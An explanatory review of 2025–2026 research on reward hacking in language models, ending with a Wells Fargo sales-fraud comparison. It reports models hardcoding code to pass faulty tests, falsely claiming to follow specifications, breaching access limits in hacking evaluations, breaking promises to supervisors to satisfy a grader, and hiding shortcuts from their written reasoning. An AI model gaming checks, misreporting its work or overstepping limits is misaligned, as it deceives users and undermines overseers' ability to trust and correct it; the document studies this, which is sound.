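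### Recognising a conflict and resolving it wrongly

Ozer and Nti's programming tasks come closer to showing what models know when they act. Each of the 20 tasks had a written specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. In one task, the function had to convert Celsius to Fahrenheit, but a test expected 100°C to be 210°F instead of 212°F. Ozer and Nti told the models to follow the specification and not to edit the tests. They also said they would accept the task when all the tests passed, a condition no honest solution could meet.

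Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 runs and reported the faulty test in 238. The other five models cheated most of the time. Two AI judges read the reasoning and reports from every run in which a model cheated, and the percentages below are shares of those runs.

| Model | Runs with cheating, of 120 | Recognised the conflict | Called its own approach a hack, hardcoding or cheating | Explained the conflict clearly to the user |
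|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 | 88% | 31% | 18% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 | 99% | 35% | 36% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 100% | 42% | 29% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 | 100% | 17% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 83 | 100% | 57% | 84% |

GPT-5.6 and Gemini reveal only summaries of their reasoning, so they may have recognised the conflict more often than the figures show. Across all five models, the reasoning showed that the model had recognised the conflict in 97 per cent of the runs with cheating, so these models had not overlooked the specification.

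The models could still have been wrong about which instruction the user cared about more. DeepSeek's reasoning in one run included the line "The tests are the source of truth since I can't modify them." This isn't absurd, because people often protect a file they regard as authoritative. Models broke the ban on editing the tests in only 27 of the 467 runs with cheating. In the rest, they changed their own code until the faulty test passed.

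A user is very unlikely to want a temperature converter that is wrong only at the boiling point of water. In about a third of the runs where the model cheated, it also considered whether a grader, reviewer or auditor would notice. In one run, GPT-5.6 considered whether the grader would catch a special case. Someone who thinks they are doing what was asked has little reason to worry about being noticed, although Qwen sometimes seems to have expected a reviewer to agree with it.

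The models differed even more in what they told the user. Kimi cheated as often as Qwen, but it usually explained the conflict and asked for a correction to the test. Gemini never explained the conflict clearly, and in 53 per cent of its runs it said or implied that its code followed the specification. A mistake about whether the test or the specification took priority can explain Kimi's behaviour much better than Gemini's.

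### Do clearer instructions stop the cheating?

Ozer and Nti then added guidance to the prompt and ran all seven models again. This time, neither the two Claude models nor the five models that had cheated in 88 per cent of comparable runs cheated at all. In 279 of the 280 runs, the model left the faulty test failing and reported the conflict.

Ozer and Nti describe the addition as one sentence saying that the specification takes priority, but it also included instructions not to change the code to fit the faulty test and to explain the conflict in the report, along with an assurance that reporting a conflict was an acceptable outcome. A model that had misunderstood the priority would stop cheating after reading this. So would a model that had known what the user wanted but was determined to finish with a success, because it now had an honest way to succeed. The experiment therefore shows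 that the models could comply, but not that misunderstanding had caused the cheating.

An experimenter could test this by telling some models only that the specification takes priority, while acceptance still depends on the tests, and telling others only that reporting a conflict counts as success. If telling models the priority were enough to stop the cheating, misunderstanding would be the better explanation. If only the promise of acceptance stopped it, the models probably understood the user but gave more weight to succeeding.

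Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues came close to making this comparison in eight settings, five of them unrelated to programming. In one, a model had to complete several small jobs and save the answers, but the file describing one job was empty. A program would check only that every job had an answer in the right format. Claude 3.7 Sonnet read the checking program and invented a summary of an article it had never seen. When the researchers told models to skip any job they couldn't do, the rate of invented answers fell to 7 per cent for Grok and below 3 per cent for every other model. The models evidently knew the information was missing, since they could skip the job when allowed to.

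Permission to give up usually reduced gaming less in the programming settings, which also had a faulty test. Across the settings with impossible tasks, it greatly reduced gaming by models from OpenAI and xAI, but the other models gamed just as much or slightly more. Telling models not to use the specific exploit lowered the rate of gaming for every model but one, which had rarely gamed before. With this instruction, models almost stopped logging invalid sales to meet a quota, but it had less effect on the programming tasks. No single explanation fits all of these results.

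Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues acknowledge that some of their settings may be ambiguous in ways they didn't notice, but reply that in most settings at least one model rarely gamed. This shows that a model could find the intended reading, but the models that gamed may still have missed it. The researchers' results on reasoning effort are more helpful. If models cheated because they read the task carelessly, they should have cheated less when they had more time to think. Instead, all six models compared gamed more often at high effort than at low effort, although for three of them the difference could be due to chance.

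Tests by AI companies and outside evaluators also show that the effect of an added instruction varies widely. *Reward Hacking*, an online digest of Anthropic's tests, gives figures for Claude Opus 4.6 and the newer Claude Mythos Preview on impossible tasks, with and without an instruction against reward hacking. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave the model simulated hacking exercises with apparent internet access. AISI then changed the instructions to forbid internet use.

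| Test | Model | Cheating or violations before | After the added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible programming tasks (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Impossible programming tasks (Anthropic) | Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Impossible tasks using a computer screen (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 24.0% | 31.6% |
| Impossible tasks using a computer screen (Anthropic) | Claude Mythos Preview | 13.3% | 3.8% |
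| Simulated hacking exercises (AISI) | GPT-6 Astra | 12.0% | 0.4% |
| Contradictory tests (Ozer and Nti) | Five models that had cheated | 88% | 0% |

The instructions that worked best specified exactly which action was off limits or what to do instead. A general request not to cheat helps only if the model already classifies the planned action as cheating and would drop it when asked. If the request fails, either condition could be missing.

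The AISI result seems to support misunderstanding as the explanation, because violations fell from 60 in 499 runs to 2 in 500 once the limits were explicit. But AISI also examined a subset of runs that were more likely to produce violations, and in all of them Astra had considered what was in scope. It often asked for permission and then sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies. Astra seems to have noticed that the case was doubtful and decided it in its own favour. OpenAI attributes similar misbehaviour by models in its employees' programming work to a mixture of overeagerness and reading instructions too permissively. The models assume that they may do anything not clearly forbidden. A person who reasons like this about an inconvenient rule has partly misunderstood it, but he had a motive for misunderstanding it.

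### Explicit rules and false permission

In *The Troy Moment*, Zhang (2026) told models from the start that their tests contained a contradiction and that they must not edit the tests, which removed much of the ambiguity about what was asked. Three models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, each worked on several versions of seven software repairs. None edited the tests, even after reading that another agent had done so without punishment.

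The exceptions came when a message falsely claimed that somebody in charge had authorised the edit. GPT-5.6 then edited the tests in two of seven runs with a full set of tools. Gemini did so in one of five runs with different instructions, and undid the change on its next turn. In these cases the model may have believed it had permission. If so, it was wrong about who could change the rules and did not knowingly break them.

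Zhang's count covers only edits to the tests. In Ozer and Nti's experiment, GPT-5.6 never edited a test either, but it cheated in 86 per cent of runs by writing code to fit a faulty test. Zhang's instructions also forbade this, but her main measure wouldn't have detected it. The low rates therefore show that models usually obey a clear ban on editing a file, but not that they have stopped gaming the task. Many of the comparisons also use fewer than seven runs.

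The wording of the instructions clearly affected how a model ended an impossible task. Under Zhang's own instructions, Claude Fable 5.1 nearly always reported the problem to a human. When other instructions told it to stop if it found a faulty test, and it had no message about other agents or permission, it stopped without reporting anything. Fable seems to have followed its instructions quite literally, so a user who forgot to ask for a report wouldn't get one.

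### Searching for answers that are not there

Models still look for answers that don't exist, as o3 did. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave recent models 20 difficult repairs from three large software projects, after removing every trace of the real solutions and cutting off the network. Nearly every model searched for them anyway, first in the project's records and then elsewhere on the computer. The models usually made an honest attempt first and searched after it stalled, mostly on the hardest problems.

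Such a search doesn't require a false belief. If looking takes a few seconds and a correct answer is valuable, the search can be worth trying even when it is unlikely to succeed. Gui instead calls it a shortcut that models learned from training tasks that accidentally contained the answers. Different models used similar sequences of steps, which fits this explanation, but Gui didn't examine their training.

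The search is also less clearly cheating than the behaviour in the other studies. It is usually sensible for a programmer to check whether somebody has already fixed a bug. Gui defines reward hacking as seeking the answer itself or information from after the task's starting point, but he mentions no rule against this when he describes the instructions. Some models did recognise that they were in a benchmark, where looking up the answer defeats the purpose. The others may have taken the task for an ordinary repair.

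### How often do the newest models cheat?

In OpenAI's tests of two models released in 2026, GPT-6 Astra tried to get round restrictions far less often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In July, agents in one of OpenAI's hacking evaluations broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face while trying to improve their scores. OpenAI then built a test from extremely hard hacking exercises, with an easier route to the answer through a system that the model had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that system in 55.4 per cent of runs, and GPT-6 Astra never did. In a separate test, the models met a warning or a refusal of access during office work. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round it in 64 per cent of runs and Astra in 19 per cent. The models must have known about the barrier, since it was in plain view, but they may have misjudged what it covered.

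Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, told readers not to be reassured when specific kinds of misbehaviour drop from a high rate to about zero, according to the AI news publication Transformer. OpenAI itself says that a rate of zero on this test doesn't show that Astra would respect every limit elsewhere.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports average cheating rates for Anthropic's newest models of about 10 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 and 30 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, on a benchmark still in development. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash has the highest rate in any of these tests, having cheated in all 120 of Ozer and Nti's runs. These rates can't be used to rank the companies, because the tasks differ and some are designed to tempt models to cheat. Opus 5.5, for example, never cheated in Ozer and Nti's tasks.

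On one task where Fable 5.2 often cheated, peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent. The line didn't describe what the user wanted, so it couldn't have corrected a misunderstanding directly. It might have made the model read the task more carefully, but more probably the model already had some idea that the shortcut was unwelcome. The same line lowered the older Fable 5.1's rate only from 57 to 53 per cent. This doesn't show that Fable 5.1 misunderstood the task, because a model that knows it is cheating might continue even when told that its behaviour is being measured.

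## Does correcting the reward remove the gaming?

Some of the models in these tests probably learned to cheat because their training rewarded it. Better rewards help a good deal, but a faulty reward isn't the whole explanation. In training experiments, some models cheated even though they were trained on a correct reward, and developers kept some models trained on a faulty reward from cheating by other means.

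*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) describes a case where the quality of the reward mattered a lot. A language model had to explain decisions by citing the features behind them, and the researchers could calculate exactly how good each explanation was. After they trained the model on that exact score for 150 steps, its score on new problems rose from 0.73 to 0.84 in one run and 0.91 in another. They also trained the same starting model on weaker checks. One check tested only whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision, and the model learned to pad its list, citing eight features in one late explanation when three settled it. Another check, based only on the outcome, gave the model nothing to learn from in 137 of the 150 steps, and its true score ended at 0.71, no better than at the start. A further flaw in the checking did no harm, so a faulty reward doesn't always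 produce gaming.

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* reports a similar contrast for a 2-billion-parameter model that answered questions about charts. A reward that depended only on the answer's format rose 4.7-fold, while accuracy rose only 1.1-fold. Rewards that took account of the answer itself produced more than four times as much accuracy per unit of reward gained.

### A correct reward and the wrong goal

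*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard example of goal misgeneralisation, which dates from 2022. An agent in a video game earned its reward by collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right, not to look for the coin.

The reward here was correct, because the designers wanted the agent to collect the coin and rewarded it for that. But on every training level, an agent that ran right and an agent that looked for the coin would have behaved the same way and earned the same reward, so nothing in the training favoured one goal over the other. If the designers move the coin to the left, the agent that runs right will miss it.

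The agent that misses the coin differs from the system that flipped the Lego block, which earned its reward without doing what its designers wanted. This agent gets neither the coin nor the reward, so it isn't gaming the reward. Judged by the reward, it makes a mistake, but it may be very good at getting to the right-hand end. The designers' mistake was in their choice of levels, and they could correct it by putting the coin in different places during training.

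A language model could develop a tendency to cheat in much the same way, as in the earlier example of a model that learns persistence from honest successes. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* also speculates that training a chatbot to be eager to please, using only conversations that offer no opportunity to cheat, might lead it to cheat later when it gets the chance.

### Honest answers that taught cheating

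*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025) tested whether a model could learn to cheat from honest answers alone. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini a set of programming problems. Each problem came with a few tests, one of which was wrong. The model could pass the wrong test only by adding a special case for it, which counted as cheating.

The researchers told the model to pass the tests even if this meant special-casing its solution, and warned that it wouldn't get a reward otherwise. With this instruction it cheated 28 per cent of the time. They sampled ten answers to each problem and threw away the cheating ones, which left 146 honest examples. They then trained the model on these examples with the instruction removed, as if it had been answering an ordinary request.

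On new problems of the same kind, the trained model cheated significantly more than it had before. The researchers also tried the other combinations of answers and instructions:

| Answers used for training | Instruction to pass the tests | Cheating after training |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | Kept | Less than before |
| Honest | Removed | More than before |
| Cheating | Kept | Slightly more than with honest answers and no instruction |
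| Cheating | Removed | Most of all |

They attribute the rise to the reasoning that came with the answers. Half of the honest examples mentioned the tests in their reasoning, 32 per cent stated an intention to pass them, and 20 per cent noted that one was wrong. In one example, the model considered working around the incorrect tests before it wrote a good function for finding the smallest of three numbers. Training on such examples reinforced both the honest function and thinking about how to satisfy the tests.

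An invented example shows how the second effect can outweigh the first. Suppose the model normally thinks about the tests in 10 per cent of its answers and cheats in half of those, so it cheats 5 per cent of the time. With the instruction, it thinks about the tests in 60 per cent of its answers and still cheats in half of those. If we throw away the 30 cheating answers in every 100, 70 remain, and the model thought about the tests in 30 of them, or 43 per cent. A model that learns to imitate these answers will think about the tests about four times as often as before. Training on the honest answers should make it less likely to cheat when it thinks about the tests, but unless that chance falls from 50 per cent to below 12 per cent, it will cheat more often than before.

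The same examples would improve a model that already thinks about the tests 90 per cent of the time. This fits what happened when the researchers trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's honest answers. GPT-4o cheated more afterwards, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated a lot to begin with, cheated less. Every model still cheated more than it did after training with the instruction left in.

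The results from other models also help rule out subliminal learning, in which a model passes a trait to another copy of the same model through data that seem unrelated to the trait. Subliminal learning would not be expected to carry over to different models, though it may have added to the effect in GPT-4o-mini.

Cheating left in the honest examples is unlikely to explain the effect. An AI judge missed two or three cases, but the researchers found these by hand and removed them. They had also first seen the effect in a multiple-choice version, where the model picked one of two programs and no judge was needed to identify the cheat. A better objection is that they never trained a model on the programs without the reasoning. If cheating had still risen, the reasoning could not be the explanation. In the discussion under *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, another reader points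 out that training and testing differed slightly, because the researchers filtered out cheating answers in one and not in the other.

The experiment is also artificial, because the researchers used an instruction to provoke the suspicious reasoning and then hid the instruction. They say this is almost certainly not why leading models cheat today, but they worry that some ordinary kind of training might also make a model think more about cheating. If so, even a perfect detector of cheating answers might not stop it from cheating more.

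A model can also learn to cheat before anyone rewards it. Wang (2026) presents Countdown-Code, a small environment in which a model can either solve a mathematical puzzle or tamper with the program that checks the solution. Models learned to tamper during supervised fine-tuning, in which they imitate sample answers, even when only a small fraction of the samples contained tampering. If a developer then wrote a flawless reward, the model would already have learned to cheat.

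### Less gaming with the reward unchanged

Researchers can also reduce cheating by using different instructions for generating answers and for training on them. In recontextualisation, a method from 2025, a model answers under an instruction that discourages cheating and is then trained as if it had answered under one that permits it. The model learns to behave well even when it is allowed to cheat. It games the reward less, although the reward still favours cheating.

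Part of the reason is that training can reinforce only what the model does. If the model rarely cheats in its training answers, there are few cheats for the faulty reward to reinforce. This alone would only delay the problem. If each round of training multiplied the odds of cheating by 1.1, then lowering the starting rate from one answer in 100 to one in 10,000 would delay it by about 48 rounds. To do more than delay the problem, the change of instruction has to push the model towards restraint in every round, more strongly than the reward pushes it towards cheating.

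*Steering RL Training* sets a demanding standard for methods of this kind. The researchers left a loophole in the training environment, applied interventions, and compared each model with one trained without the loophole. An intervention succeeded only if its model cheated no more than the loophole-free model and did the task at least as well. A method that prevented cheating by making the model too cautious to solve hard problems would fail.

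### Permission to cheat

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. They studied reward hacking in the company's production training, where the reward reinforced cheating on programming tasks. In one cheat, which *Confusion around the term reward hacking* describes as "comically sneaky", the model changed the rule for comparing its result with the correct one so that the two always counted as equal, and every test passed.

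Models that learned to cheat this openly also behaved worse in situations unlike those in training, which AI researchers call emergent misalignment. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* suggests that this happens because the model comes to treat the grader's approval as a separate target from doing the task. The bad behaviour spread less when the training instructions said that exploits were acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting, even though the reward was the same.

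We can see why permission might matter by imagining two models that face a task where cheating earns 1 and an honest attempt earns 0. One does whatever its instructions allow, and the other tries to pass even by means its instructions forbid.

| | Obliging model earns | Ruthless model earns |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions forbid the cheat | 0 | 1 |
| Instructions allow the cheat | 1 | 1 |

If the instructions forbid the cheat, training favours the ruthless model's motive. If they allow it, both models cheat and earn the same reward, so training favours neither motive. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay on the motives that training might select, similarly says that inoculation prompting can help a well-intentioned model score nearly as well as any other.

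The same thing could happen at the help desk. If the manager says technicians may pick easy tickets this month, those who listen to her will earn the largest bonuses. If she has asked them not to, the largest bonuses will go to those who ignore her, and she may then promote them.

Permission reduces the harm that comes from learning to cheat, but it doesn't necessarily reduce the cheating itself. In the table, permission makes the obliging model cheat when it otherwise wouldn't have. Recontextualisation is meant to reduce the cheating itself. A developer who wants a useful programming assistant needs less cheating, because a model's good behaviour elsewhere doesn't help a user whose program is broken. A developer who mainly fears that a model will sabotage its overseers might accept some extra cheating in training to prevent that.

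Permission may also appear to work when it has not. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues argue that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment behind particular cues in the context. A model may then behave well in most tests but misbehave when a prompt contains the right cue. A developer would have to test the model with prompts that resemble its training, as well as ordinary ones, to find out whether the bad behaviour had gone.

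### Penalising the reasoning instead of the shortcut

Developers can make matters worse by correcting the wrong thing. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google penalised shortcuts and accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

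An engineer who looked only at the reasoning would have thought that the penalty was working. The model need not have intended to hide anything. It was penalised for a shortcut only if it discussed it, so training favoured saying less. Reasoning that leaves out the shortcut itself exploits a faulty reward, because it scores well but isn't what the developers want.

Google gives the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The episode also matters for research on whether models know they are cheating. Ozer and Nti could tell that models had recognised a conflict between the specification and the tests because the models wrote about it. If training had taught those models not to mention such conflicts, the same cheating would have looked much more like an honest mistake.

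### Do models come to pursue the reward itself?

A model that aims to do the task and a model that aims only to satisfy its grader behave identically as long as the grader rewards the right things. Correcting the reward therefore can't remove the motive to satisfy the grader, and makes it harder to see. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, looked for this motive by changing what models believed about their graders.

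The researchers trained two copies of each model to predict the text of thousands of invented documents, such as blog posts, company memos and training manuals. Models absorb most of their knowledge through this kind of training. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's automatic grader preferred one style of programming and users preferred another. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If both copies follow the grader's supposed preference, their beliefs about the grader are influencing them more than their beliefs about users.

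The researchers had to give the grader and the users opposite preferences. In early trials, they described only one party's preference at a time, and models assumed the others would agree. A helpful model might reasonably think that users like whatever style the grader rewards, and adopt it for their sake.

The researchers applied this method to four checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, which are copies saved at different stages of its reinforcement learning. The checkpoints came from a training run aimed at ability, without any safety training, so they aren't the o3 that OpenAI released. Averaged over 14 programming tests, later checkpoints sided with the grader more than earlier ones did, whether the grader conflicted with the user, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. When the documents set users, leadership and the law against each other, the results changed much less during training.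 This suggests that later checkpoints weren't simply better at absorbing documents, since that should have changed these results a lot too.

A further test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to complete its programming task. One copy had learned that the grader rewarded completing tasks while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

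| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint broke the promise about as often before it saw any documents as it did after learning that dishonesty was rewarded. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty did change its behaviour, and it then kept its promise even though its developers supposedly wanted the opposite. The checkpoint showed a similarly large gap in a test where it could succeed only by falsifying reports to a regulator.

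The late checkpoint seems to have understood what its developers wanted. In one transcript, it recalled both that the leadership regarded broken promises as a serious failure and that the grader would run tests, and it decided to break the promise. The researchers chose this transcript because it was striking, so it doesn't show how often the model reasoned this way. But a model that knows both what its developers want and what the grader rewards, and acts on the latter, is making something close to a best response if its goal is the grader's approval.

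Training on a faulty reward seems to strengthen this tendency. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* also covers two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained with a reward that accepted any solution that passed the tests. Both had learned to edit the tests. The researchers measured how far each model's choice between two programming styles shifted towards the one the grader supposedly preferred. The average shift for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, was 33 percentage points before this training and 86 after it. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 points to 15. The invented documents contained nothing about editing tests, so these models had apparently learned something broader than how to edit them.

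The method is better for comparing versions of one model than for determining whom a model serves. When the researchers trained a version of gpt-oss-120b to please users, the method still showed the model leaning slightly towards the grader on three of four tests. They think the training was too weak to overcome the original model's leaning. Most of the tests also involved short programming tasks, and the models didn't always recall what the documents had taught them while they worked.

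In a first attempt to repeat the o3 result with another model, vigji (2026, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*) didn't find the effect. The model was Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. This may mean that reinforcement learning doesn't always make models care more about the grader. But Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training many times before the method worked reliably, and they warn that a negative result on a new model might come from a poor set-up.

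Whether these results show that models want reward depends on the definition of wanting. Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its beliefs about the grader guide its behaviour, even if it wants approval only as a means to something else. *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, which appeared before the o3 study, said that nobody had yet observed a reward-seeker, meaning a model that cares about reward as an end in itself. The o3 study shows that a model's honesty can depend heavily on what it thinks the grader rewards, but it doesn't establish that the model cares about reward as an end in itself.

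### Why varied training may not help

The obvious remedy for the agent that ran to the right is to train it with the coin in many places. More varied training works for any goal that coincides with the intended one only in some situations, because it will include situations where the two differ. But it doesn't correct a model whose goal is to satisfy its grader. If the grader is right in every new situation, that model will do the right thing in each of them, and training will never give it a lower score than a model whose goal is the task itself.

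Varied training may even favour such a model. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) presents a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as working out what the grader rewards.

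In the simpler model in *Physics of RL*, which led to the same prediction, the rarer the habit of thinking about the grader is at the start, the more varied the training has to be before the habit takes over. Each tenfold fall in the habit's starting frequency multiplies the required variety by roughly the same factor. Making the habit rare beforehand therefore raises the limit on how much variety a developer can safely use in this model, but doesn't remove it.

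But caring about what the user wants also works in many environments, at least if the graders are good, so variety could favour that too. Redwood Research argues that seeking reward is only one of several motives that would score very well, and that it has no special advantage over the others. Comparing o3 with Olmo 3 can't show which motive variety favours, because the two models differ in many ways besides the variety of their training, and OpenAI hasn't published the details of o3's training.

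A reward determines which outputs training reinforces. When several motives would produce the same outputs, which one the model learns also depends on what it was like before training and on how its instructions presented the task. Geodesic's *Toy Models of Initialisation Effects on RL Dynamics* uses a simple mathematical model to describe a "rich-get-richer" effect, in which a tendency that is already common gets more chances to earn reward, so training strengthens it further. The same correct reward, applied to different starting models, could therefore produce one model that cares about the task and another that cares about its grader, both with perfect scores.

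## Should the agent or the scheme be held responsible and changed?

When someone games a measure, we can ask why they did it, who is to blame, and what should change. People often confuse these questions when they argue about gaming, although answering one doesn't settle the others.

Suppose a banker opens an account that a customer never asked for, because he will lose his job if he misses his sales target. If he cares most about his job, this may be his best response. He has still wronged the customer, and the fact that he benefited doesn't excuse him, just as it wouldn't excuse a burglar. But an error can be innocent. A new banker may tell customers that a debit card comes with every account because his manager told him so. We would hardly blame him, but someone has to correct him, or he will keep giving people cards they don't want even after the bank abolishes its targets.

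The best remedy may also depend little on who is to blame. A bank might prevent more fraud by dropping a target than by dismissing the people who cheated to meet it, even if all of them deserved dismissal.

### The sales goals at Wells Fargo

The American bank Wells Fargo wanted long-term relationships with its customers, and tracked them by counting the products it sold, such as checking accounts and credit cards. In September 2016 the authorities imposed $185 million in penalties on it. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *One Take on the Report of the Independent Directors of Wells Fargo* (2017), staff had opened 1.5 million accounts and issued 565,000 credit cards without customers' consent. (The figure for accounts is an estimate of how many may have lacked consent.)

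Much of what we know about the causes comes from Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), which a committee of four independent directors prepared with an outside law firm. Every level of the branch network had sales goals, and the bank ranked staff against one another. Leaders called some goals "50/50 plans" because they expected only half the regions to meet them. Some regional managers phoned their subordinates several times a day to ask about sales. During an annual campaign in Los Angeles, district managers in costume formed a gauntlet, and each manager had to run past them to a whiteboard and report their sales.

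The bonuses were modest. In early 2012 a banker who made about nine qualifying sales a day could earn $250 for the quarter, and one who made 13 could earn $800. The second banker made roughly 250 more sales for an extra $550, or about $2 per sale. Missing the goals could harm a banker far more than losing the bonus, because managers sometimes moved or dismissed people who missed them.

The bank dismissed about 5,300 employees for sales misconduct. John Stumpf, the chief executive, believed a few bad employees were responsible. In November 2013 he asked how many people the bank was dismissing for it and learned that it was 1 per cent of the branch network's staff. He and other leaders took this as good news about the remaining 99 per cent.

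The directors replied that the 1 per cent counted only the people the bank had caught, and that the number would grow over time. Their point holds even allowing for the bank's high staff turnover. For example, a branch network with 100 jobs that replaces 30 people a year will employ 250 people over five years. If it dismisses one person a year for cheating, it will have dismissed five of them, or 2 per cent, not counting anyone who cheated without being caught.

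The directors blamed the sales goals and the pressure to meet them. As the goals became harder, allegations of misconduct rose from 288 in the second quarter of 2007 to 1,469 in the last quarter of 2013, and nearly tripled per employee. A newspaper exposed the problem in late 2013, which may have prompted some of the later reports. But the share of new accounts into which customers paid more than a trivial sum also fell, from about 90 per cent in 2005 to below 80 per cent in 2012, and that figure doesn't depend on anyone reporting a colleague. Both trends reversed after the bank slowed the growth of its goals and put more effort into detecting misconduct. It did both at about the same time, so we can't tell how much each helped.

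### Why didn't everybody cheat?

Bill Tayler, one of the researchers who named surrogation, offered a rival explanation with Michael Harris in a Harvard Business Review article, which NZ Herald reprinted. They argue that Wells Fargo's strategy was to build relationships, never to sell each customer more products, and that employees came to treat the bank's measure, a count of products, as the strategy. But they also write that employees "rationally responded" to the tracking by maximising the numbers, which employees could do without confusing the measure with the strategy.

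The explanations differ in what they imply about employees who had the same goals and didn't cheat.

| Explanation | Why some colleagues stayed honest | How the cheats should behave |
|---|---|---|
| A few bad employees | They had better characters | They cheat even when the goals are easy |
| Best response to pressure | They could meet their goals honestly, had gentler managers or other job offers, or disliked cheating more | They hide it, and stop when the pressure ends |
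| Surrogation | They kept the customer relationship in mind | They see little reason to hide it |
| Local practice | Nobody had taught them to cheat | They cheat in the way their branch does |

Character alone can't easily explain why misconduct rose and fell with the goals. Surrogation doesn't explain the worst cases well, because the people involved hid what they were doing. One branch manager entered false telephone numbers for customers, and told her staff to do the same, so that the bank couldn't reach those customers for its satisfaction survey. Another manager, whose teenage daughter had 24 accounts, can't have thought the girl needed them.

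The lawyers read 1,341 records of investigations that ended in a dismissal or resignation. Most of the employees admitted what they had done, usually citing pressure to sell and seldom mentioning bonuses. This explanation makes them look somewhat better, and the lawyers chose a disproportionate number of managers, but it is consistent with the bonus figures. The records also support the idea of local practice, since employees took improper sales techniques with them when they moved. One East Coast manager had learned on the West Coast to present debit cards as part of an account.

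Surrogation is more plausible for people further from the customer. Some managers made their sales scorecard their only objective and may well have stopped asking what it was for. Surrogation is less plausible for Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the branch network, because she warned Stumpf in a 2004 email that paying bankers for sales per day alone was "asking for trouble".

The lawyers studied employees who had been caught, so we can learn little from their findings about those who stayed honest. A comparison would have to establish whether honest bankers had easier goals, different managers or firmer principles. It would also have to include people who had left, because staff turnover was at least 30 per cent a year from 2011 to 2015 and some of them presumably left because they couldn't meet the goals honestly.

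A scheme can therefore raise the share of cheats in a branch without corrupting anyone. Suppose 20 per cent of new recruits are willing to cheat. Each year 40 per cent of the honest staff leave because they miss their goals, but only 20 per cent of the cheats do, and the bank replaces everyone who leaves. Cheats will eventually make up a third of the staff. A manager who then blamed the problem on dishonest staff alone would overlook the fact that the scheme had driven out honest staff at twice the rate of cheats.

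### Bad apples and bad barrels

Psychologists who study misconduct at work speak of "bad apples", meaning dishonest people, and "bad barrels", meaning organisations that encourage dishonesty. In 2010 Jennifer Kish-Gephart, David Harrison and Linda Treviño pooled more than 30 years of research on unethical decisions at work and found that both matter. People with a manipulative outlook were more likely to make unethical choices, and so were people in organisations where everyone looked out for themselves. People also behaved better when the harm was serious and easy to foresee. Most of this evidence is correlational, so it can't show how much a given person would change in a different organisation.

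Several of the factors were more strongly linked to what people did than to what they said they intended to do. The researchers hadn't expected this, and suggested that some misconduct is impulsive rather than calculated. If so, a banker who opens a false account may be acting without thinking, rather than making a best response or confusing the measure with the goal.

An experiment can test the effect of a scheme by giving similar people different goals. The IBM Center for The Business of Government's *Can performance measures create undesired behaviors?* (2019) describes one by David Welsh and colleagues, in which some people had a goal defined by results and others had a goal of learning. In the first group, 61 per cent inflated their results, compared with 44 per cent in the second. If nobody cheats only when the goal is to learn, then 44 per cent of people would have cheated with either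 goal, 39 per cent with neither, and 17 per cent only with the results goal. So changing the goal helped, but most of the cheating would have happened anyway.

### Who is to blame?

Blame depends on what people knew, what harm they did and what they stood to lose by acting differently. A banker who forged a signature to keep his job has a better excuse than one who did it for a bonus, though neither excuse is good. A banker whose manager told him to open accounts first and get customers' consent later may have an excuse if he was new, but a weaker one after a year.

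The leaders' responsibility doesn't reduce the bankers', because blame isn't a fixed sum the two groups share. The leaders knew the goals were producing accounts nobody used, and tolerated them as a by-product of selling. A designer can reasonably accept some gaming when preventing it would cost more than it saves. But these leaders didn't weigh this properly, because they gave too little thought to the fees customers might pay on accounts they didn't know about, the misuse of customers' personal details, and what a scandal would do to the bank.

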